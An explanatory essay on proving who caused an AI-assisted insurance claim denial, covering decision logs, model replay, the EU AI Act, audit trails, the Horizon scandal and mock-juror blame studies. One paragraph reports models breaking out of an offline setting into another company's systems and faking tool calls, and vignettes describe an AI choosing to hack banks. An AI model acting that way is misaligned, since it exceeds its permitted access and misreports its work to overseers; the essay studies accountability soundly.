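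One of Janssen's examples is whether a human could have intervened. A list of actions shows that a decision went through, but not whether anyone had the authority and time to stop it. The insurer would therefore also need to record whether the reviewer could override the system without a supervisor's approval, and how many claims were waiting. Janssen presents the two conditions as necessary but not sufficient, because a record can meet both and still be incomplete or false. A planned experiment would test the idea by giving three panels of experts increasingly detailed records of the same cases, but Janssen has not yet reported any results.

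### What a complete log leaves open

In the structural causal model of the denied claim, the log records the values of the variables: the system recommended denial, the bonus was in force, the reviewer denied the claim and the insurer refused to pay. It does not contain the equation for the reviewer's decision. The entries would be identical whether either pressure alone would have led the reviewer to deny the claim or both were needed. The 70 seconds and the unopened medical record are also consistent with either automation bias or the bonus.

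A more detailed log would still not establish whether the recommendation changed the reviewer's decision. Eye-tracking data could prove that the reviewer looked at the recommendation, but not what they would have decided without it. An investigator needs to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and the insurer has to set up that comparison deliberately.

### Rerunning the software

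The insurer can test the software by replaying the decision with the same model version and settings, changing one input and seeing whether the recommendation changes. If the file lacked a specialist's letter, for example, the insurer could add the letter and run the model again.

Some models give different answers to the same input. Kainan and Hershman (2026) note in *Agentic process evidence* that an AI agent may take a different path when it receives the same request twice. The insurer would then need many reruns. Suppose the model recommends denial in 92 of 100 reruns with the original file and in 15 of 100 with the letter added. If those rates are accurate, the probability of necessity for the missing letter is at least (92 − 15)/92, or 84%. This lower limit holds without the no-prevention assumption because the insurer chose which reruns included the letter.

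Replaying an AI recommendation is possible only if someone kept the right version of the system. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, an analysis by Piernot published in November 2026 by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that companies using an outside AI service often log the inputs and outputs but not the model version, the prompt, the documents the system retrieved, the thresholds, or the later processing that shaped the result. The supplier may update or replace a hosted model, so a system that an insurer tested in spring may behave differently by autumn. Without a record of the changes, it may be impossible to establish which configuration produced the recommendation.

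Rerunning the system on the logged inputs shows the insurer why it recommended denying the claim, but not why the reviewer agreed, and the reviewer's decision cannot be rerun in the same way. If enough other reviewers judged the same claim without seeing the recommendation, the insurer would learn how often reviewers deny it, but not what this reviewer would have decided without the recommendation.

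### Withholding the recommendation at random

To measure how much the recommendation influences reviewers, the insurer can hide it from them for a random sample of claims. The system still logs a recommendation for each of these claims. The insurer then looks at the claims that the system recommended denying, and compares the decisions of reviewers who saw the recommendation with the decisions of those who did not.

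Hiding some recommendations from reviewers would fix the problem with ordinary business records in the earlier example, where reviewers with a bonus denied 90% of the claims that the system recommended denying but would have denied 70% of them anyway. If the system recommends denying 10,000 claims a year and the insurer hides 5% of these recommendations, it can estimate the 70% from 500 decisions. The estimated effect of the recommendation would be 20 percentage points, plus or minus about 4 points.

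The insurer could also randomise the bonus by telling the reviewer, before they open a claim, that a random draw has excluded that claim from the bonus calculation. With both random draws, the log would become a permanent version of the four-group trial. It would need to record which draws applied to each claim, and the insurer would need enough claims reviewed without either pressure.

Reviewers will notice when a recommendation is missing and may read those files more carefully than they would if the system did not exist. They may also rush claims that earn them nothing. The results are still averages rather than findings about individual claims.

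### Recording a first judgement

Recording a first judgement is the only one of these methods that allows a reviewer's decision on a particular claim to be compared with what the same reviewer chose before seeing the recommendation. If the log shows that the reviewer chose "pay" at 10:09, saw the recommendation at 10:10 and chose "deny" at 10:11 without opening anything else, the recommendation very probably changed the decision.

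The bonus may already have influenced the first judgement, so to measure its effect the insurer would have to record that judgement and also randomly exclude some claims from the bonus.

A first judgement is also less informative when the reviewer puts little effort into it. A reviewer who knows that the system's answer will soon follow may enter anything, or may guess its recommendation in order to look consistent. A judgement entered after five seconds is worth little, so the log should also record which documents the reviewer opened beforehand.

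### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets logging and oversight duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. It calls the vendor the "provider".

According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, part of its online guide to the Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must help to identify risks and major modifications, and to monitor the system in use. The article sets a minimum list of entries only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those systems must log the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. For other systems, the article does not expressly require most of the entries in the insurer's ideal log.

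Article 14 concerns human oversight and, in Janssen's summary, requires that people be able to understand the system, intervene and override it. The version adopted in 2024 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Janssen argues that a company could comply with the logging duty and still be unable to show that effective oversight was possible.

Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires the vendor to keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for logs under the deployer's control. It also requires deployers to monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer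 evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It argues that real evidence would name the reviewer and show what they had authority to decide, when they should intervene and whom they should then contact.

None of the four articles expressly requires a deployer to record its staff's targets or bonuses. A company could therefore comply with the Act's logging rules and have a detailed record of one pressure on the reviewer but no record of those targets or bonuses.

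Six months is also a short time to keep logs that may be needed in a dispute. In the case against UnitedHealth and naviHealth, the court ordered the defendants to produce records going back more than eight years. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the documents that EU financial services law requires, which may mean keeping them for longer than six months.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and school admissions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. A system already in use by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

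The insurer's claims system may never come under these rules. Annex III covers AI that assesses risk or sets prices for life and health insurance, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude systems for managing health insurance claims, because checking whether a claim is valid is different from assessing a customer's risk. The Commission published the draft in May 2026 and may still change it. If this reading stands, an insurer would have to keep logs for software that helps decide who can buy a policy but not for software that helps decide whether to pay a claim, even though the second decision can harm a sick person just as badly. The Commission takes a stricter approach to public bodies, treating some systems that assess access to healthcare as high-risk even when a case handler decides to forward the case.

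The technical standards are also unfinished. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported that by June 2026 the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and a related European standard, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. A catalogue entry for the European edition of the ISO/IEC (2025) draft lists a publication date of 14 June 2027, less than six months before the first of the Act's postponed duties applies.

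Basic logging can take little work to set up. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that set up an open-source logging tool in about 32 person-hours. Its developers could then trace each call to a language model, but the log identified only the customer organisation, not the individual who checked the result. In the insurer's case, such a log could not link a denial to a reviewer or to that reviewer's bonus.

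### When the responsible party lacks the evidence

Piernot mainly argues that the organisation with the legal duty to explain a decision often does not hold the evidence it needs. The insurer has a record of the reviewer's clicks and the terms of the bonus. The vendor may have the model version and its test results. If the vendor built its product on another company's model, that company may be the only one that knows when the model changed. Piernot adds that in some cases nobody is solely in charge of configuration and updates.

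The AI Act does not fully close this gap, because Articles 19 and 26 each require a party to keep only the logs under its own control. An insurer that never receives the vendor's version records has no duty under Article 26 to keep them. It can require the vendor by contract to attach the version and settings to every recommendation and to preserve old versions, which may otherwise be gone by the time a policyholder sues.

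Policyholders are worse off because they have neither set of records. Missing scoring evidence is also an issue in *Mobley v. Workday*, a US lawsuit over hiring software. The EU's new product liability rules allow courts to order disclosure in some cases.

The problem grows when several AI agents contribute to a decision. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that no single log then contains the whole decision, so investigators must piece it together from several agents' records. If the insurer used one agent to summarise medical records and another to recommend a decision, the second agent's log could look faultless even if the first had left out the crucial test result.

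### Access logs in malpractice cases

US hospitals have long kept a similar log. According to Abramson, Brown & Dugan's *Audit Trail Use in Medical Negligence Cases*, federal law requires healthcare providers to keep an audit trail that records each time someone opens a patient's electronic record. The trail is meant to detect unauthorised access and improper changes, but patients who sue for malpractice also use it to reconstruct their care.

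Courts have generally been receptive to requests for audit trails in the cases that legal publications describe. New York Appellate Digest's *Audit trail, i.e., metadata showing who accessed plaintiff's medical records* reports that a New York appeal court reversed a lower court and allowed a patient to obtain the audit trail in a case about treatment after surgery. The trail showed who had opened the records, where and when, and any changes they had made. Mid-Atlantic Health Law TOPICS's *Is Metadata Privileged?* describes an Illinois case in which a child died after brain surgery and the parent received two charts that allegedly differed. The hospital could not withhold the audit trail under the privilege that protects doctors' confidential reviews of one another's work.

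Audit logs are good evidence of when people opened records and whether they changed them. If a doctor claims to have checked a scan before operating, but the log shows that nobody opened it until the next day, the claim is very doubtful. Logs are weaker evidence of what a doctor understood, because a doctor may open a record without reading it, or may have heard a colleague describe the scan.

In a Kentucky malpractice case, the patient's side asked for the audit trail and for permission to create a record for a hypothetical test patient. According to Bricker Graydon's *Kentucky court allows on-site inspection of electronic medical records in malpractice case*, the court ordered the hospital to print the entire trail but refused the test patient, because pre-trial disclosure is for learning facts that already exist. A court that took the same view of the insurer's case would give the policyholder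 the complete log but would not order a replay. The policyholder's best hope would be that the insurer had already withheld recommendations at random and recorded the results.

### Horizon and the reliability of the log

Software produces audit logs, and the Post Office Horizon scandal shows the danger of trusting software output too readily. Horizon, the accounting system in British post office branches, reported shortfalls that did not exist, and courts wrongly convicted hundreds of the sub-postmasters who ran the branches.

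Since 2000, English courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is explicit evidence to the contrary, as New Law Journal's *Computer evidence under scrutiny* (2025) explains. A sub-postmaster who disputed a shortfall therefore had to find evidence of a fault in Horizon, a system the Post Office controlled. In *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the UK government acknowledged that Horizon had exposed the flaws in this presumption and asked experts how courts should treat computer evidence. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that a minister later suggested the rule might change.

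The Ministry of Justice, as quoted by BCS, the professional body for computing, attributes the convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which prevented sub-postmasters from challenging the system effectively. This is compatible with also blaming the presumption that computers are right, because that presumption does most harm when only the other side has the evidence that the computer was wrong.

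The public inquiry published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* describes that volume as an account of the human impact of misusing computer evidence and argues for urgent reform of the law. It also mentions a fault in the courts' own software that caused evidence to be lost or overwritten, or to appear lost.

The insurer's reviewer could face a similar accusation. The log has no entry for them opening the medical record, but they may have read it in a separate program that does not report to the log. Before relying on the missing entry, an investigator should have someone carry out a known series of actions on the same system and check that the log records all of them. The reviewer should also have access to the logging system's fault reports.

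### Tampering and selective retention

An organisation can use a digital signature to make later edits to a log detectable. Kainan and Hershman, of the software company JFrog, propose this for AI agents that write code. Their design links each code change to a signed record of the sessions that produced it. The record contains a digest of each session's log, which is a short string computed from the log's contents. If someone edits the log later, its digest will no longer match the one in the record.

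Kainan and Hershman state that a valid signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has altered it since, but does not show that the record was complete or true, or prevent anyone from deleting it. If the insurer's software recorded the wrong time for a recommendation, the signature would preserve the mistake. Kainan and Hershman describe a design and do not report results from using it.

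Deleting log entries can mislead an auditor even if every remaining entry is accurate. Suppose the insurer's reviewers opened the medical record in 300 of 1,000 denials. If the insurer keeps the logs of all 300 but only 100 of the other 700, an auditor will find that reviewers opened the record in 75% of cases, when the true figure was 30%. Numbering the entries consecutively and regularly depositing their digests with an outside body would reveal the gaps, but not what the missing entries contained. The events may also never have been logged. Hinshaw's *EMR and E-Discovery Part Two* notes that some medical record systems may allow the audit trail to be switched off.

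### Staff who know the log is watching

Reviewers who know that managers check the log can change what it records without changing how they decide. If the insurer criticises them for not opening the medical record, they can open it without reading it. If the insurer sets a minimum time per claim, they can leave the file on the screen while they do something else. The stated reason is the easiest entry to adapt, because reviewers will soon learn which reasons nobody questions and can give one of those even when their real motive was a bonus.

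A log is most reliable before anyone attaches rewards or penalties to it. An insurer that wants to know whether reviewers read the files could occasionally ask a question that only someone who had read the file could answer, or insert closed claims with known errors in the recommendation. Both checks would be harder than a log to satisfy with a few extra clicks.

More detailed logging also intrudes on privacy. *Engaged AI Governance* warns that identifying individual overseers could conflict with data protection. A log that times every action is a form of workplace surveillance, and one that stores inputs for replay must contain policyholders' medical records. The insurer could replace names with codes and let only an independent investigator match them, but it cannot discard the reviewer's identity altogether without losing the connection to the bonus. It also cannot replay a recommendation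 after deleting the file the system used.

### A model's stated reasons

If the insurer's system uses a language model, it may produce an explanation with each recommendation, such as "deny, because the patient has not tried physiotherapy". The log should keep this text because it may have persuaded the reviewer. But the explanation is another output of the model, not a record of the process that produced the recommendation. Kainan and Hershman's design would store a model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning text it writes before answering. A signature on that text would prove only that nobody had changed it.

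An AI agent's reports of its actions need the same caution. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models that were supposed to stay offline broke into another company's systems. The review found faked tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. If the insurer's system includes an AI agent, the log entry for "medical record retrieved" should therefore come from the server that holds the record, not from the agent's report.

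Replay can partly test an explanation. The insurer can add a record of physiotherapy to the file and run the model again. If the recommendation changes to payment, the lack of physiotherapy did matter. If the model still recommends denial, the explanation may be false, or the recommendation may have been overdetermined, since the high cost of the treatment, for example, might also have been enough to produce it. To tell which, the insurer would have to lower the cost in the file and run the model with and without the physiotherapy record. If the model then recommends denial only when the record is missing, the lack of physiotherapy is enough for denial at the lower cost, and the original explanation was incomplete rather than false.

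## How people and mock jurors assign blame

Even with a complete log, somebody has to decide who was responsible for the denial. Juries, managers and public inquiries rely mostly on everyday judgement and rarely build causal models. Courts often treat causation as a matter of common sense. Psychologists study everyday judgement by describing an incident to volunteers and asking who caused it or who is to blame.

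The volunteers know only what the researchers told them, and their answers can change when the same events are described differently, so those answers are not evidence of what caused a denial.

### Who chose the harmful act

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies with people in the UK and the US. In the basic story, an AI system hacks bank accounts and causes millions of dollars of losses. Participants rated how much each party had caused the losses on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so the ratings need not add up to 100.

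In Study 1, 50 participants read that a user had asked an AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI had decided by itself to hack accounts. On average, they gave the AI a causality rating of 80.4 and the user a rating of 42.2. They also blamed the AI more (78.4 versus 45.0). The AI had acted last, had broken the law and had chosen to do so, and any of these could explain the result.

Study 2, with about 160 participants, varied who made the choice. When the user had explicitly told the AI to hack the bank, the order reversed, and the user scored 82.0 to the AI's 62.2, even though the AI still acted last. When the AI chose the method, it scored 79.5 and the user 50.9. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no significant difference. Participants therefore cared more about who had chosen the crime than about who acted last.

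Study 3 swapped the roles, so an AI gave the instruction and a person carried out the hacking. The table compares its causality ratings with those from Study 2.

| Instruction | Human instructs AI | AI instructs human |
|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking the bank | Human 82, AI 62 | Human 84, AI 56 |
| Make money; the recipient decides to hack | Human 51, AI 80 | Human 93, AI 27 |

A human always scored higher than an AI in the same role. For example, a person who hacked the bank on instructions scored 84, while an AI scored 62. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people expect a human to be free to refuse, but see software as more tightly bound by its instructions.

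The right-hand column is closer to the insurer's case, where the system recommends a specific act and a person carries it out. It suggests that people would see the reviewer as the main cause of a denial and the recommendation as a substantial one. But the comparison is loose, because hacking a bank is obviously a crime, whereas denying a claim is routine and often correct. Nobody in the stories had a manager, a target or a bonus, so the studies cannot show how people judge a workplace incentive.

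### Adding parties to the story

Study 4 added the company that had developed the AI. In one version, the company knew from its tests that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the company had skipped the tests. Participants rated the developer about as causal as a user who had ordered the hacking or an AI that had chosen it. Adding the developer hardly affected the AI's ratings but lowered the user's, especially when the user had asked only for money.

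Study 5 divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a component that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the component scored 78, the language model 69 and the user 25. The user had scored 51 in Study 2, where the request was the same and only the description of the software differed.

The insurer's lawyers might make the manager seem less important to a jury simply by describing the AI system as several components. The size of the effect is uncertain, though, because the two groups came from separate rounds of recruitment and had average ages of about 38 and 45, so some of the 26-point fall could reflect differences between the participants.

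### Doctors who follow or reject AI advice

Experiments with mock jurors come closer to the reviewer's job. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited about 2,000 US adults in March 2020 and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who met their criteria, mainly by passing comprehension checks. Each participant read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

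Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 members of the US public, 1,358 members of the German public and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Higher ratings mean participants found the decision more reasonable.

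| AI's advice and doctor's response | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| High dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In a 2020 experiment, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if the AI had recommended the high dose, a difference of 1.22 points for the same treatment and the same harm. Among doctors who gave the high dose, following the AI also raised the score by 1.22 points, from 3.87 to 5.09. Giving the standard dose rather than the high dose added 0.68 points, whether or not the doctor followed the AI.

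By 2023, following the AI added only 0.42 points to the US public's ratings. The original pattern held, as Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise, but the effect had shrunk to about a third of its former size. Americans may have become less impressed by AI advice, although the later study also worded its question differently. German doctors rated accepting either dose almost the same, so they may be more willing than the public to excuse a colleague who follows unusual advice.

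Neither experiment included a doctor who worked without AI. The experiments can therefore show that following AI advice looks better than rejecting it, but not whether a doctor is better off receiving advice than working without it.

### When the AI was right and the doctor was wrong

A 2025 study in the journal *NEJM AI* did include that comparison. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 people judged two invented lawsuits against radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In one, the radiologist had overlooked bleeding in a stroke patient's brain.

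| What participants learned about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its "no bleed" results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Disagreeing with a correct AI therefore hurt the radiologist much more than sharing its mistake helped. The lead author, Michael Bernstein, suggests that people assume AI gets everything right, and become more sympathetic to the radiologist when they learn that it makes errors. Participants who learned that the system rarely misses a bleed may also have concluded that this one was hard to see.

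A follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested whether the order of work matters. All 282 participants read that the AI had correctly flagged a bleed and the radiologist had rejected its finding. When the radiologist had examined the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 75% sided with the patient, compared with 53% when the radiologist had examined it first without the AI and then again with it.

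AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports a suggestion that jurors reward reading a scan twice as careful judgement and may see reading it once as passive deference to the machine. Deference does not fit, since the radiologist who read the scan once had overruled the machine. Jurors may have thought that looking twice showed more care.

The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, with the same consequences, so the extra reading did not change who caused the injury. Participants were judging whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, not who caused the injury. An investigator who used their verdicts to measure causal responsibility would wrongly conclude that the radiologist's had fallen.

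### What a reviewer risks by overriding

*How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021), a commentary on medical AI, predicts that liability will influence whether doctors follow AI advice. The insurer's reviewer could make a similar calculation, but the result would depend on what the system recommends.

If the system recommends denying a valid claim, the bonus and fear of blame both encourage the reviewer to agree. Agreeing earns the bonus and provides the kind of protection from blame that Albright thinks led Kentucky's judges to follow recommendations. If the reviewer overrides the system and pays, no policyholder will sue, but the reviewer loses the bonus and may have to explain the payment to the manager.

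If the system recommends paying the claim, a reviewer who denies it to earn the bonus resembles the radiologist who rejected a correct finding, and a jury would probably judge the reviewer harshly. Fear of blame then gives the reviewer a reason to resist the bonus. Making the system recommend denial more often would weaken that reason as well as add pressure to deny claims.

Recording a first judgement before seeing the recommendation might protect the reviewer from blame, as the double reading protected the radiologist. But reviewers who knew this could enter a hasty first judgement just to protect themselves.

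### When the decision maker profits

The doctors in these stories gained nothing from their decisions, but Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, studied people who did. First, 60 decision makers chose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 and giving 40 to a carbon-offsetting charity. Some had read advice written by a person or GPT-4 recommending one of the options.

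Then 633 US evaluators decided how much to punish such choices. Each evaluator could spend up to 20 of their own 70 points, and the decision maker lost three points for every point spent. The researchers carried out the punishments chosen by a random tenth of the evaluators.

| Advice received before a selfish choice | Average points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| None | 5.41 |
| To be selfish | 4.34 |
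| To be generous | 6.12 |

Evaluators punished decision makers 20% less if they had been advised to be selfish, and 13% more if they had ignored advice to be generous. The punishment did not differ significantly between advice written by a person and advice written by an AI, even though evaluators held selfish decision makers more responsible when the advice came from an AI.

Part of this effect may come from a dislike of people who ignore advice. Evaluators punished even generous choices slightly more when the decision maker had been advised to be selfish, spending about 2.2 points compared with 1.9 without advice. The ovarian cancer experiments suggest something similar, because following the AI made either dose look more reasonable.

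If the result applies to the insurer, a recommendation to deny would only slightly excuse a reviewer who took the bonus. Everyone who chose selfishly gained the same 40 points, so the experiment cannot show how much of the punishment was for the gain. Each evaluator also judged all ten combinations of advice and behaviour, which may have made the advice more noticeable than it would be in a single case.

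### The moral crumple zone

The idea of the moral crumple zone comes from Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away. The operators shut off the emergency pumps because misleading readings led them to think there was too much water. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no instrument that showed the water level directly, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

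The other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the plane's nose when he needed to lower it. US news reports focused on the pilots. The autopilot had worked as its certification required, so the pilots appeared to be the only part of the system that had failed. Yet Airbus had already begun replacing sensors of this type, and the controls did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing.

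*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to a nurse who has to check a medical chatbot's advice and takes the blame for missing a dangerous recommendation. Porter and colleagues add that the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue, but not the most culpable.

Elish shows convincingly that this can happen, but a few well-chosen accidents cannot show how often. Elish also describes a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its software indicated to technicians that it had not delivered a dose when it had. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. The technicians could not have seen the fault, and by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the machine.

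### Where the blame goes when the AI cannot take it

Experiments give mixed support to the theory of moral crumple zones, in which a person's blame exceeds their control. The bank-hacking studies contradict a simple version of it, because participants blamed an AI that chose the crime more than they blamed its user, and they treated the developer as a major cause. The high ratings for a user who ordered the hacking do not support the theory either, because that user was in control.

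Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*. They asked 199 US participants to divide 100% of the fault for incidents such as a leaked manuscript or deleted business data among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. They then told participants that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

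In the first round, 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI. Three of them happened to give identical answers for one incident but responded differently when they could no longer blame the AI:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, all three participants | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second round, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second round, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
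| Second round, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A gave the AI's whole share to the deployer. Participant B increased everyone's share in proportion. Participant C gave more to the victim and the user, and reduced the deployer's share.

Participants assigned fault to the AI in 97 of their first-round answers. In 71 of these (73%), the victim, the user or both later received noticeably more fault than they would have if the deployer had taken over the AI's share. Much of this increase was only proportional rescaling, as with participant B. The victim or the user received more fault than proportional rescaling would give them in 26 of 95 answers (27%). The user did in 16 of the 95 (17%), which is the pattern the moral crumple zone predicts.

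The choice between 73% and 27% depends on whether the deployer should be held responsible for its AI as an employer is for an employee, which no experiment can settle. The study also had no group that repeated the task with the AI still available, so some of the shifts may have been ordinary changes of mind.

### Features that move the blame

The most useful explanation for these differences comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who asked whether each party had contributed to the harm, had an obligation to prevent it, and was able to prevent it. Among parties that had contributed unintentionally, the one with more of the other two features (obligation and ability) received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, against 58% expected by chance. However, parties with identical features received shares within 10 points of each other in only 37% of comparisons. A jury's ranking of the manager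 and the reviewer may therefore be fairly predictable, but the exact percentages will be much less so.

The format of the question also affects how people assign blame. When shares must add up to 100%, blaming the AI leaves less blame for everyone else, but with separate scales people can blame the AI without blaming anyone else less. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that people who emphasised an AI's agency when explaining their judgements blamed its developer more, while those who objected to blaming machines tended to blame developers less.

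Having a choice affects how responsible operators feel. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI system left each person with one, two, four or six possible actions. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they chose. Those with only one option felt less responsible than the rest, but those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six.

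Having a second option was enough to make people feel responsible for the crash, even though no available action would have saved the drone. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering "pseudo-choices" that give the operator no real control. The insurer would be offering a pseudo-choice if it gave the reviewer an override button but had a supervisor reverse every override.

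The reviewer in the insurer's case made the final decision, had access to the medical record, had a duty to read it and stood to gain money, all of which attract blame. A jury might be more lenient if it learned that the insurer allowed only three minutes per file, or that the score was wrong in a way the reviewer could not have seen. The manager also had a duty and could have changed the bonus, so the results suggest that jurors who knew this would blame the manager heavily. But none of these experiments included a manager who designed an incentive, so this prediction is untested.

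## How courts handle several causes of one harm

Jurors have to follow a judge's instructions, which break the question of responsibility into steps. In a US negligence case, they first decide whether the defendant's carelessness helped to produce the harm, which makes it a factual cause. They then decide whether it was a legal cause, or "proximate cause", which requires the harm to be within the foreseeable risks that made the conduct careless. If several parties pass both steps, apportionment divides the damages among them.

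Suppose the insurer wrongly refused to cover a treatment, the policyholder could not afford it, and their illness got worse. The refusal is a factual and a legal cause of the worse illness. If the policyholder also crashed their car on the way to deliver an appeal, the refusal would be a factual cause of the crash, because they would not otherwise have made the journey. It would probably not be a legal cause, since car crashes are not among the risks that make it careless to refuse a valid claim.

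In *Doull v. Foster* (2021), reproduced on FindLaw, the highest court in Massachusetts explained these steps. A jury had found that a nurse practitioner negligently failed to diagnose blood clots in a patient's lungs, but that this did not cause the patient's death, so the nurse owed nothing. The patient's family argued that because the death had several possible causes, the judge should have asked whether the negligence was a "substantial contributing factor". The court disagreed because a harm can have any number of but-for causes. For example, if the insurer's reviewer would have denied a claim only under both pressures, each pressure is a but-for cause of the denial.

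### When either cause would have been enough

Lawyers call overdetermination "multiple sufficient causes". *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes* (Kohn, 2022) describes the classic case, *Anderson v. Minneapolis* (1920). Sparks from a railway engine started a fire, which joined another fire of unknown origin and burnt the plaintiff's property. The other fire would have done the same damage alone, but the court made an exception and held the railway liable.

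The American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and academics, adopted this approach in section 27 of its Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the common law. Under section 27, when each of several acts alone would have caused the same physical harm at the same time, "each act is regarded as a factual cause of the harm". The NESS test gives the same answer. Restatements do not bind courts, but Massachusetts's highest court adopted the rule in *Doull v. Foster* and told judges to explain it to jurors with the example of two fires.

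Section 27 would greatly improve a policyholder's chances against the vendor. According to the insurer's trial, and assuming that neither pressure ever prevents a denial, the recommendation was a but-for cause of 20 of the 80 denials made under both pressures. The bonus was a but-for cause of 10. Section 27 adds the 40 to 50 denials for which either pressure would have been enough:

| Test | Denials caused by the recommendation | Denials caused by the bonus |
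|---|---|---|
| But-for test | 25% | 12.5% |
| But-for test plus section 27 | 75–87.5% | 62.5–75% |

A civil claimant must usually show that causation is more likely than not. Neither pressure meets that standard under the but-for test, but both do under section 27, though a court might also want evidence about the particular claim.

The second row assumes that both pressures were operating when the reviewer decided, as the Massachusetts instruction requires. If reviewers always accepted the recommendation before thinking about the bonus, the figure for the bonus would fall back to 12.5%.

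Kohn notes that few modern cases apply *Anderson*, perhaps because forensic evidence usually shows that one cause acted first. Unlike fires, a reviewer's motives leave no traces that investigators can date, so courts may face the *Anderson* problem more often in disputes about AI-assisted decisions than they have in disputes about physical damage.

### When one of the causes is innocent

A factual cause leads to liability only if the conduct behind it was wrongful. The vendor may have tested its system carefully and breached no duty, even though the recommendation was mistaken. The insurer could then admit that the bonus was improper but argue that the recommendation, which involved no breach, would have led to the denial anyway.

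Section 27 would still count the bonus as a cause, but it does not settle the damages. Sebok (2024), in *Damages*, discusses a draft of the Restatement's volume on remedies that tries to do so:

| | Both causes wrongful | One wrongful, one innocent |
|---|---|---|
| At the same time | Both wrongdoers can owe damages | The draft takes no position |
| One after the other | The first wrongdoer pays for the whole loss | The wrongdoer pays only for losses before the innocent event |

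The draft takes no position in the top right cell, which covers the insurer's argument, because two principles conflict there. A wrongdoer should repair the harm that follows from the wrong, but should not have to pay for a loss that nature would have caused anyway. The policyholder might avoid the problem by suing for breach of contract, because the insurer owes payment on a valid claim whatever led the reviewer to refuse it.

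Sebok also objects to the bottom row. A careless cyclist ends the career of a basketball player who had five years left on a contract worth $1 million a year. A year later, a careless doctor causes the same disability. Under the draft, the cyclist owes $5 million, but would owe only $1 million if the later cause had been a disease instead of the doctor. Sebok sees no reason for the difference, but one possible reason is that the doctor can argue that the player's career was already over. If the cyclist could stop paying too, the player would get less compensation than if the doctor had not been careless.

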